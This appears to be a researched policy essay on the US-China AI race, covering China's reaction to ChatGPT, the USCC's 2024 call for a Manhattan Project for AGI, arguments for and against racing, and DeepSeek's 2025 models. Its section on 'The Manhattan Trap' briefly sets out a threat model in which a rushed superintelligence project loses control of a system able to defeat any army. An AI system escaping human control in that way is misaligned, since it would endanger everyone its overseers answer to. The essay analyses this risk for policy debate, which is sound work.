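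The usual measures also had little to do with large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. China released two in 2020 against America's 11, and each country released 30 in 2021, according to a Chinese state-run count reported in ThePrint's *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020*. But that count gave late copies the same weight as original models. In 2022 Tsinghua University in Beijing published a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then two years old. Matsakis (2023) wrote in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* that Chinese laboratories had typically followed American advances by one to two years. A specialist who knew this history had no reason to think China was level with America in November 2022.

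### What Chinese officials and executives said

On 5 March 2023, at the annual session of the National People's Congress, reporters asked Science and Technology Minister Wang Zhigang about ChatGPT. Wang replied that Chinese researchers had worked on the same techniques for years, but OpenAI had done it better. He said that football is all dribbling and shooting, but it is not easy to be as good as Messi. CGTN's *Sci-tech minister* (2023) gives his conclusion in English as China "may still need some time to catch up with OpenAI".

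Some newspapers abroad exaggerated Wang's remarks. South China Morning Post's *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (2023) quoted him as calling ChatGPT's ability to answer in real time "very difficult to achieve". *"ChatGTP Technology Level, Hard to Catch Up" China's Confession*, a South Korean report in The Asia Business Daily based on that article, described ChatGPT as a whole as "very difficult to catch up" with. Wang's admission was narrower, but it was still unusual for a serving minister to concede in public that an American company was ahead.

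Translations in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* show that delegates to the congress and its parallel advisory body were more alarmed. Two of them proposed spending from which they would have benefited. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared AGI to the atomic bomb and warned that the gap with the United States might keep widening. He wanted the state to treat AGI as a new "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Liu Qingfeng of the speech-recognition company iFlytek acknowledged "a certain gap" and asked for public computing centres that ran on Chinese hardware.

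Zhu also said that six months earlier, many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable, and that ChatGPT had made the public feel it was within reach. Chinese readers therefore learned both that the Americans were ahead and that the technology was worth more than they had supposed. Learning only that the technology was worth more could also have started a rush to build chatbots.

It is less clear how many people changed their minds. Chen reported in February 2023 that ChatGPT had taken Chinese society by storm. But OpenAI did not offer it in China, and most people there could not easily try it. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who founded the AI company 01.AI, said in May 2024 that "China's users didn't have a ChatGPT moment", according to Fortune (2024). Lee was promoting his own chatbot at the time and had reason to belittle the earlier ones. Still, the people known to have changed their minds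 were executives, researchers, investors and some officials.

### Two months or three years

Over the next few months, well-informed people gave very different estimates of how far behind China was.

| 2023 | Who | Estimate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A Microsoft executive | months, not years | American AI research |
| March | Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu | two months at most | ChatGPT |
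| April | Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the start-up Baichuan | level by the end of the year | ChatGPT |
| April | Wang Xiaochuan | two to three years to catch up | GPT-4 and the future GPT-5 |
| May | Experts in the Chinese press | 18 months to three years | ChatGPT |
| June | Wang Xiaochuan | three years behind | The United States |
| October | Robin Li | level | GPT-4 |

Some of the disagreement arose because the comparisons had different targets. ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, two days before Baidu presented its own chatbot. Li was comparing Baidu's chatbot with ChatGPT. Wang told TMTPost, a Chinese technology site, that he could match ChatGPT within the year but would need two or three years to match GPT-4 and its successor. Liu Qingfeng chose an even easier target. According to Jiang in *How quickly are China's ChatGPT-style services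 catching up with Microsoft-backed OpenAI?*, he promised in May that iFlytek would beat ChatGPT in Chinese by October.

The estimates also did not distinguish the size of the gap from the time needed to close it. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is *L* months behind its American rival and improves *r* times as fast. It reaches the rival's current level in *L*/*r* months. Because the rival keeps improving, the laboratory needs *L*/(*r* − 1) months to catch up, and it never does if *r* is 1 or less. A two-month gap therefore takes two months to close at double the rival's speed and eight months at 1.25 times its speed.

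In a speech to Baidu staff on 4 May, Li complained that people had quoted his "two months" out of context, according to Wenxuecity's *李彦宏内部讲话* (2023), a repost of the text. He said the important question was how long it would take to close the two-month gap, which might happen soon or never. Wang's best-known remark, in Stars and Stripes (2023), was that China was three years behind but might not need three years to catch up. He may have meant reaching the American level of June 2023, which would only require Chinese companies to improve faster than American ones had, or drawing level with American companies as they kept improving, which would require Chinese companies to improve more than twice as fast.

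Both men also had a commercial interest in what they said. Li ran a listed company with a new product and nervous shareholders. Wang was raising money for a start-up and said that all companies, "big or small, are all on the same starting line", which would mean Baidu's long experience gave it no head start. A large gap between China and the United States suited a newcomer, as long as investors believed it could be closed.

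Outsiders had little means of checking this, since Baidu at first let only invited users try its chatbot. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* reported that one early tester on the Chinese forum Zhihu gave it 65 out of 100 and said GPT-4 deserved 90. Fortune (2023) reported that Li announced in October that Baidu's new model, Ernie 4.0, had caught up with GPT-4, which was then seven months old. Even if Li was right, the gap by this measure was longer than the two months he had claimed in the spring, though neither figure is as reliable as later measurements on common tests.

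### More than 100 models in a year

Li regarded ChatGPT as a threat and led Baidu's response himself, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Charge Part 1* (2023). Baidu could build on its Ernie language models, the first of which it had introduced in 2019. Managers reportedly kept staff working around the clock and refused them leave over the Chinese New Year to meet the company's launch date.

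The launch of Ernie Bot on 16 March went badly. Li showed recorded videos to avoid the kind of mistake Google had been mocked for when it first demonstrated its chatbot a month earlier. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% and closed 6.4% down, according to ITPro's *Baidu unveils 'Ernie' AI, but can it compete with Western AI rivals?*. Investors may have been judging the demonstration more than China's position, and opinion improved once people could use the product. Testers found it fast and fairly good at mathematics, but clumsy in its answers and weak at writing code. Some users noticed that it seemed to translate Chinese requests into English before drawing pictures. They suspected Baidu of borrowing foreign technology, which the company denied.

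Other companies followed within weeks. Alibaba presented its chatbot on 11 April, and the image-recognition company SenseTime launched one at about the same time. iFlytek released its own in early May, and Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance also developed models. Wang Xiaochuan started Baichuan on 10 April with $50 million. He was the third well-known entrepreneur that spring to announce a Chinese rival to OpenAI, after Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan (Dou, 2023, *Sogou Founder Sets Up USD50 Million AI Startup*).

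Caixin Global's *Year in Review* (2023) cites a consultancy's count of about 130 large language models launched by Chinese organisations between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them since January. About half of the "hundred models" therefore predated the 2023 rush. Launches rose from 30 in 2021, or two and a half a month, to about nine a month in 2023. But the pace was already rising steeply before ChatGPT came out, so its release accounts for only part of the increase.

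The numbers are also a poor guide to quality. By autumn even Li was critical, telling a conference in Shenzhen that China needed a million AI applications but not 100 large models, and that repeatedly developing the same thing was an enormous waste, according to Fortune China's *李彦宏:不断重复开发大模型是极大浪费* (2023). Baidu already had a leading model and would have gained if its competitors had stopped building their own.

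### State race or commercial imitation

In February, Beijing's city government promised to support firms that were building rivals to ChatGPT. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, which examined a sample of 26 models, found that Chinese language models had already depended on cooperation between government, industry and universities before then. According to China Media Project, state media began calling the rush to build models the "Hundred Model War", a phrase that recalls a Communist offensive against the Japanese army in 1940.

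Yet a government set on beating the United States would hardly have let its companies build the same product a hundred times over, especially when American controls made the necessary chips scarce. Kou Gang, a professor who advised the March session, complained that Chinese institutions imitated and competed with one another more than they cooperated, and that the country's computing centres did not work together. Zhu's call for a national AGI programme also implies that he did not think China had one.

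Commercial motives are enough to explain the rush to release chatbots in China. ChatGPT was unavailable there, so the first company to make a good copy could hope to win the world's largest internet market without competing against it. At Baidu's launch, Li said that the company was presenting an unfinished product "because the market demands it", and that it was "not a tool of confrontation" between the two countries, according to The Decoder's *Between censorship and innovation*. Baidu depended on American chips, so he would have denied any confrontation in any case. The American response is better evidence of a commercial motive. Google and others also rushed out chatbots that winter, and they were reacting to a competitor's success rather than a foreign country's lead.

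Investors put $4 billion into Chinese AI companies in the year to mid-June 2023, compared with $26.6 billion in the United States, according to Preqin figures in IEEE ComSoc's repost of a Bloomberg report. The Chinese deals were mostly small investments in copies of a proven product. China had more than two-thirds as many deals as the United States, but its average deal was less than a quarter of the size.

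### Limits on access and the 2023 rules

While Chinese companies hurried to build chatbots, the authorities made it harder to use them. In February 2023 regulators told Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, not to offer access to ChatGPT, which state media called a potential "helping hand" for the US government. The authorities were concerned about political speech. A Chinese chatbot called ChatYuan went offline within three days of its release, after it had listed the country's economic problems and named Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From ChatGPT to ChatCCP*.

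On 11 April, the day of Alibaba's launch, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required security reviews and conformity with official ideology (Shan and Chua, 2023, *The ChatGPT Rush Hastens China's Race in Artificial Intelligence*). It also held companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of everything their systems produced, which no language model could guarantee.

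The final version, published in July and in force from 15 August, was milder. It called for companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, promised support for innovation, and exempted systems not offered to the public. But chatbots still had to uphold "core socialist values", and in practice companies needed official approval to launch them publicly. Regulators approved the first eight models at the end of August, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. By then, Baidu had been waiting five and a half months to open Ernie Bot to the public.

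A government that believed it was in a desperate race would probably not have held back its leading company for so long. But the delay shows less caution about AI itself than it might seem to, because the rules dealt mainly with what chatbots told the public. Laboratories could train stronger models while they waited, so China could have raced toward AGI under these rules as long as it did so out of public view.

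In one sentence of its statement from a regular meeting on the economy on 28 April, the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, for an environment that favoured innovation, and for attention to preventing risks. The Chinese term is the usual translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include ChatGPT. The leaders did not specify the risks, but given the draft rules of that month, they probably had political control at least partly in mind. The sentence shows that the subject had reached the top of the party within five months of ChatGPT's release. It is too short to show that the party had decided to race, and the evidence on that question comes mostly from later policy.

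### American confidence

In the United States, ChatGPT largely reversed the mood of 2021. Matsakis described America as the trailblazer and China as a follower. In June 2023, the researchers Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans overrated Chinese AI and could regulate their companies without losing the lead. But the Microsoft executive who put the gap at "months, not years" counted a state-backed Beijing laboratory among the world's three leaders. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected China to reproduce something like ChatGPT fairly quickly, since such products soon spread to other leading laboratories.

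For most of 2023, American laboratories saw each other as their main competitors. In February, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added ChatGPT's technology to its Bing search engine, and Microsoft's chief executive said he wanted people to know that he had made Google dance. Google responded with a chatbot called Bard.

China came up mainly in arguments about regulation. In March thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. Schmidt and the investor Marc Andreessen objected that a pause would help China close the gap. Two years earlier, Schmidt had wanted America to speed up because he believed China was about to overtake it, whereas he now believed America was ahead and might lose its lead. His conclusion was much the same under both beliefs, so the change in the estimated gap can't have caused it.

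### News about pace alone

Chinese observers could learn almost nothing about the American government's intentions from ChatGPT's release. A private company had released it, and the government would have allowed that whether it was racing to develop AI or holding back. A Chinese official who lost confidence in American restraint that winter would have needed other evidence, such as the chip controls.

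ChatGPT's release gave Chinese companies and delegates a reason to copy the product and ask for money, and they did so. Chinese writers in 2023 mostly treated ChatGPT as an achievement to match.

ChatGPT's release also made it easier for China to match American progress, because it showed that people would use a chatbot. Before November 2022, a Chinese company that wanted to spend heavily on one had to guess whether anyone would. Wayne Shiong, a partner at the venture firm China Growth Capital, had wondered why Chinese investors would not "dream big" on long-term research. He thought China could now catch up, because "we've been handed this assignment by the other side".

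## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said that Chinese companies were at least two years behind American ones in AI. Seven months later, with no Chinese breakthrough in between, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a crash programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body, in October 2000. According to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), the USCC must report each year on what trade with China means for American security and recommend laws and other measures. Party leaders in Congress appoint its 12 members, who hold hearings and receive classified briefings but cannot fund a project or order an agency to start one.

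### What the Commission recommended

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November, recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is the first of the report's 32 recommendations.

The plan would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide money to pay for them. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, and few companies would build a giant data centre for one year's orders. The defence secretary would also give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX Rating", the higher of two ratings that require American firms to fill government orders before their other business. A chipmaker with more orders than it could fill would have to supply the AGI project before its commercial customers.

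The recommendation includes no budget, deadline or plan for controlling an AGI system. It also defines AGI inconsistently, as both "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and able to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equalled a good engineer or lawyer would meet only the first standard, so Congress could not have known when the project had succeeded.

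All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report and agreed that this recommendation was among its ten most important. The vote shows that a race to AGI had become a respectable idea in Washington, though some commissioners may have supported the report without concluding that China was racing.

### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

People in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the Commission's report, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), and the idea reached a wide audience in June 2024 through Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI had fired him that April, by his own account for asking outsiders to comment on a safety document that the company considered sensitive (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). As Lawfare noted, he then published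 *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, while raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same ideas. He therefore had a financial interest in persuading investors. The Commission's recommendation does not name him, so the case that he influenced it rests on the timing and the shared comparison to the Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. Companies would then use it to automate AI research, and superintelligence would soon follow. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagined a billion automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade.

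Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and could even defeat nuclear deterrence if better sensors found every submarine and swarms of tiny drones disabled the missiles.

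He ranked China's best models with those of second-tier American laboratories, but thought China could catch up if it managed to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chips gave a third to a half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's. A determined state could afford the extra cost, since chip fabrication is a small part of what a data centre costs. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. America's better algorithms might be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he expected China to steal them because American laboratories guarded them so badly.

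The argument about safety is the most original part of his case. He argued that a government two months ahead of its rival would have to rush, whatever its tests showed. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at the most dangerous point, or move much of its computing power to safety research. Once its victory was certain, it could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted limits on the technology.

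"The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, forecasts that the US government will have taken over AGI development by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected officials to act once scientists agreed that AGI was close and a frightening demonstration had convinced everyone else. The laboratories would then merge, more or less voluntarily, and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He wanted this partly because of China, but also because he thought a company could not protect its secrets from a hostile intelligence service and did not think chief executives should control what might be the most powerful weapon in the world.

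Aschenbrenner was more careful about China's intentions than many who shared his conclusion. He wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), and described what China would do "if and when" it woke up to AGI. But he still wanted America to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. In the assurance game, this amounts to setting the probability that China will show restraint to zero, so no reassuring evidence from China could change the policy.

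### The evidence that China was racing

On the day of the report's release, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. The opening of testimony published in CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* shows that he had also co-chaired the February hearing on which the Commission drew for its account of AI.

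USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the recommendation, mentions AGI only in the recommendation itself. The evidence for Helberg's claim ought to be in this chapter, but its long, detailed discussion of Chinese AI covers chips, cloud computing, data, censorship and drones.

Much of the chapter covers official plans and public money, including the 2017 plan for world leadership in AI and a 2024 "AI+" initiative to spread the technology through existing industries. The government wanted to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. By June 2024 it had put about $6.2 billion into a network of data centres in western China, with more than $28 billion coming from other investors. A country would need all this whether it was preparing to race to AGI or wanted better factories and hospitals.

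Researchers at Georgetown University examined nearly 2,000 contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded between April and November 2020 and linked 119 of them to AI. Of these, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, the largest group, and about five were for command and control. The Commission warned that these figures were dated and covered only unclassified purchases.

Some of the chapter's findings are evidence against a race. Chinese chatbot makers had to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and supply another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party. Around 50 companies were building models separately, despite a shortage of good chips. The Commission judged that the United States led in most of the things AI depends on, and described China's record as one of "mixed success".

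The journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique on the same day. He had searched the nearly 800-page report for evidence behind Helberg's statement and found none. Lovely argued that wanting to lead the world in AI is different from deliberately trying to build AGI. The 2017 plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry in 2030, or about $138 billion at the exchange rate the Commission used. That is somewhat less than the $155 billion that one market forecaster expected of China anyway. A government that expected to have AGI would presumably have set a higher target.

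Lovely also found mistakes that anyone who followed the field would have caught. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". He compared the affair to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

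Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment, so someone else has to make the best case for him. The factual slips are embarrassing, but they are not evidence of what China was doing. The 2017 plan is weak evidence for either side, because it came out five years before ChatGPT, and a government that had since decided to race might well keep that secret. China had run secret crash programmes before, and the chapter cites the one that gave it an atomic bomb in 1964. The commissioners had received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex, so Helberg may have known something that readers did not.

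A secret Chinese race remains possible, but none of this is evidence of one. If the evidence was secret, the Commission could at least have told Congress that it existed. Lovely did not claim to have proved that China was holding back, and he didn't need to, because the Commission was asking for a wartime effort and so had the burden of proof. Its public evidence supported the belief that China was behind and improving, but not Helberg's claim about China's intent.

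### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* the following month. They argued that racing is a mistake even on the assumptions of those who want to race. They did not dispute that superintelligence would be as powerful as Aschenbrenner said, or argue that China could be trusted.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. Otherwise, a country a year or two behind could still defend itself, and nobody would need to win. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival, since the rival would have no reason to race if they didn't.

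Katzke and Futerman then describe three dangers of an American project. China would understand that the project could disable its nuclear deterrent, and might use hackers or conventional missiles to attack the data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. In one war game about such a race, the players who were behind regularly went to war. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

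America could avoid such an attack if China had not realised what superintelligence means, but then there would be no Chinese race to win. Secrecy could also prevent an attack, but the project would need enormous data centres and power supplies that satellites can see. Or China might prefer to wait because it thought it could win the race itself, which would mean a close contest with no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes matters worse, because Chinese spies would erase the American lead if they got in, and keeping them out would give China more reason to attack.

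A project that survived this would then have to keep control of what it built. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it improves so fast that nobody else can catch up. But the faster it improves, the less time engineers have to check whether their safety methods still work. If those methods failed, the project could lose control of a system able to defeat every army in the world.

The last danger is that, if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the system (a company, a project director or a few officials) would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over China. A hurried, secret project could therefore end the liberal democracy that advocates of a race want to protect.

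The project would face the three dangers one after another, so if it had an 80% chance of getting past each (an invented figure), it would have only a 51% chance of getting past them all. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments should prefer mutual restraint, and that each would keep to it if it were moderately confident that the other would too. Inspections would therefore not need to be perfect. They think an agreement limited to superintelligence would be easier to verify than one on AI in general, because the largest training projects stand out from ordinary commercial computing, and no army or economy yet depends on superintelligence.

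### Does the trap hold?

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example that favours racing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead.

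The example leaves out the other two dangers, and adding one of them can reverse the conclusion. If the project also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk of going ahead would be 23.5%, and stopping would be safer. Reasonable people can disagree about all of these numbers.

Aschenbrenner had already made what is probably the best reply when he objected to treaties. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. An agreement to have none would be far less stable, because the first country to break it would dominate the rest. He thought a ban on superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason. If inspectors needed four months to discover a secret project, and a three-month lead was enough to win, a government that kept the agreement would find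 out a month too late.

This is a serious problem for Katzke and Futerman, because they share the assumption that causes it. A faster arrival of superintelligence would strengthen their argument that racing is dangerous, but it would also weaken their argument that cheating will be discovered in time. They also concede that verification would become harder if engineers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with much less computing power. Their answer has to be that no sensible government would cheat, because it would face the same risks of war and loss of control. But a government may still cheat if it thinks its own engineers are more careful than everyone else's.

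The two-year lead in Aschenbrenner's plan is meant to put China so far behind that it accepts American terms. But he also expected "tremendous" incentives for a country about to fall permanently behind to strike first, so his offer would reach China when an attack looked most attractive. China would also have to trust the United States to keep its promises after it no longer needed to. Chinese generals could read Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had written that democracies might use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

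Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner about the value of racing while the rival holds back. They rate it far below mutual restraint, because winning would still expose the winner to risks it might not survive. Aschenbrenner rates it above mutual restraint, because he thinks a large enough lead makes the risks manageable. If he is right, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even if it trusts the other to hold back.

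He also has an answer to the claim that America has no reason to race if China is unsuspecting. America could build up its lead now, since China might start racing later. That is a reasonable plan for a quiet programme but a poor argument for the Commission's proposal, because hardly anything would prompt China to race sooner than an act of Congress creating a Manhattan Project to beat it.

### The German bomb

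The original Manhattan Project also began with a belief about a rival. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Leo Szilard's help, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb.

US officials were slow to pursue the atomic bomb. Situational Awareness recounts that Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000, and that for months Washington ignored a 1941 British finding that a bomb was feasible. The full effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner uses this history to warn against delay.

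The original Manhattan Project also shows that a country can go on fearing a rival's programme after the rival has scaled it back. In 1942, as the American project was growing, German army officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they left their physicists with a modest programme of reactor research. The Americans and British did not know this and continued to fear that they were behind. The Manhattan Project eventually employed about 130,000 people and cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money.

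In November 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found German scientists' papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that the German threat had gone. Almost nobody else left, and the work continued. In August 1945 the United States used the bombs against Japan.

The fear of a Nazi bomb in 1939 was reasonable on the evidence that Szilard and Einstein had. Even a small chance of one justified a great deal of spending, and restraint was not an option because the United States and Germany would soon be at war. The precedent should worry anyone who uses it because the project continued even after evidence suggested that Germany was not close to a bomb. By 1944 it had its own generals, factories and purposes. Winning also did not give America a lasting lead. Soviet spies had obtained key information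 from inside the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The comparison also fails in an important way, because the Commission proposed its AGI project publicly and in peacetime. The Manhattan Project was secret, so it could not provoke Germany into a race, and the news of Hiroshima astonished captured German physicists.

### Whether it was a shock

The recommendation gave Americans almost no new information about China. The Commission had gathered published facts that showed China behind, and specialists already knew most of them. The new information was that a bipartisan body now favoured a race. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy, and that most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China rather than a race to superintelligence.

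A Chinese official could have learned more from the recommendation, though still not much. Congress created the Commission to look for dangers in the relationship with China, so its members were likely to propose something bold whatever the president intended. If such a recommendation is 1.2 times as likely when the American government is racing as when it is holding back, an official who was 75% confident of American restraint should become about 71% confident. If Congress had passed and funded the programme, that ratio might have been ten, and the same official's confidence would have fallen to 23%.

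Other American signals that autumn deserved more weight than the report. Three days before it came out, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two weeks after it, the Commerce Department issued chip controls, and China responded with its ban on metal exports.

Congress did not create the programme in the following year. Its annual defence act of December 2025 told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, rather than race to acquire it. The large investments came from private companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google alone spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025. That is more than ten times the cost of the original Manhattan Project, and it weakened the argument that only a government could pay for AGI. It did not affect Aschenbrenner's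 other reasons for wanting a government in charge, which were security and control.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project proved more popular than the proposal itself. On 24 November 2025, a year after the report, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directed the Department of Energy, which inherited the laboratories that built the bomb, to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and biotechnology.

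| | The Commission's proposal | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Acquire AGI before China | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Main builders | AI, cloud and data-centre companies | National laboratories, with companies as partners |
| Money | New multiyear funding from Congress | Whatever Congress has already appropriated |
| Priority over other orders | DX rating | None |

The order described a race for global technological dominance, but it did not set AGI as a goal. Better scientific tools might help someone build AGI, as would better chips or cheaper electricity. Judging by the order, the Genesis Mission was a large science programme that invoked the Manhattan Project but did not carry out the Commission's recommendation.

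The Commission's own emphasis also shifted. In 2025 it asked Congress to adopt a national goal of being first in quantum computing by 2030, and described how advances in China's factories, robots and batteries reinforced one another. A paper by Luong, one of its policy analysts, which the Commission published in March 2026, went further. Luong read the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI as "general AI", meaning broadly capable systems for raising productivity. In her account, American laboratories were betting on the largest models, while China was betting on wide use of cheap open models. She left open whether China had chosen this course or the chip controls had forced it.

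A staff paper does not bind the commissioners, and Luong still described the two countries as competing. But she warned that Chinese companies would collect factory and robot data that American firms could not match, even if American models stayed ahead. An American crash programme could reach AGI first and still do little to reduce that data advantage.

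## DeepSeek's January 2025 models

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that few Americans had heard of a week earlier. The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng had founded it in 2023.

DeepSeek showed an early version of its R1 model in late November 2024 and released another model, V3, on 26 December. Specialists were already watching the company, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, called V3 "excellent", according to The Decoder, but the public took little notice. The finished R1 came out on 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Within a week, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT to top Apple's American App Store, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025).

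Nvidia's shares fell from $142.62 to $118.51 in one day, according to *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* (Athrappully, 2025). A Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore put the loss in market value at $589 billion, more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia also held. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them, each fell by more than 10%. Apple and Meta, which do not sell AI chips, rose that day. Investors were evidently more worried about demand for chips than about Chinese supremacy in AI.

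### What DeepSeek had built

V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, makes training much cheaper than for a model of the same size that uses every parameter for every token.

To make R1, the engineers started from V3 and trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of "reasoning" model with o1 in September 2024, but had kept the method secret. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers described a method simple enough for others to copy. They gave the model a problem in mathematics or programming, had it write 16 answers, and used a program to check which were right. The training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

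advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58, so the training makes answers like the right ones more likely.

The researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero without showing it any examples of human reasoning. During training, its success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back and correct its own steps. But the answers mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so the researchers added examples of clear reasoning and further training to produce R1.

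### The $5.6 million figure

Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million. With 2,048 chips running at once, training would have taken about 57 days.

Some Americans thought the reported cost was a lie. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes a 24 January post in which the entrepreneur Neal Khosla called DeepSeek a Chinese state operation that had faked its low costs to make American AI unprofitable. A rough calculation makes it unlikely that the cost was faked. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8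 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Dividing by the reported chip-hours gives about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, an achievable rate that is a third of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure. Outsiders cannot check the number of tokens, but the cost is about what one would expect for a model of this design.

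The figure covers only the official training run. DeepSeek's engineers said in the same report that it left out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. Heise's *DeepSeek*, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, described the figure as probably a small part of the total bill. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a similar criticism in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, and later added a note that DeepSeek had been open about the omissions.

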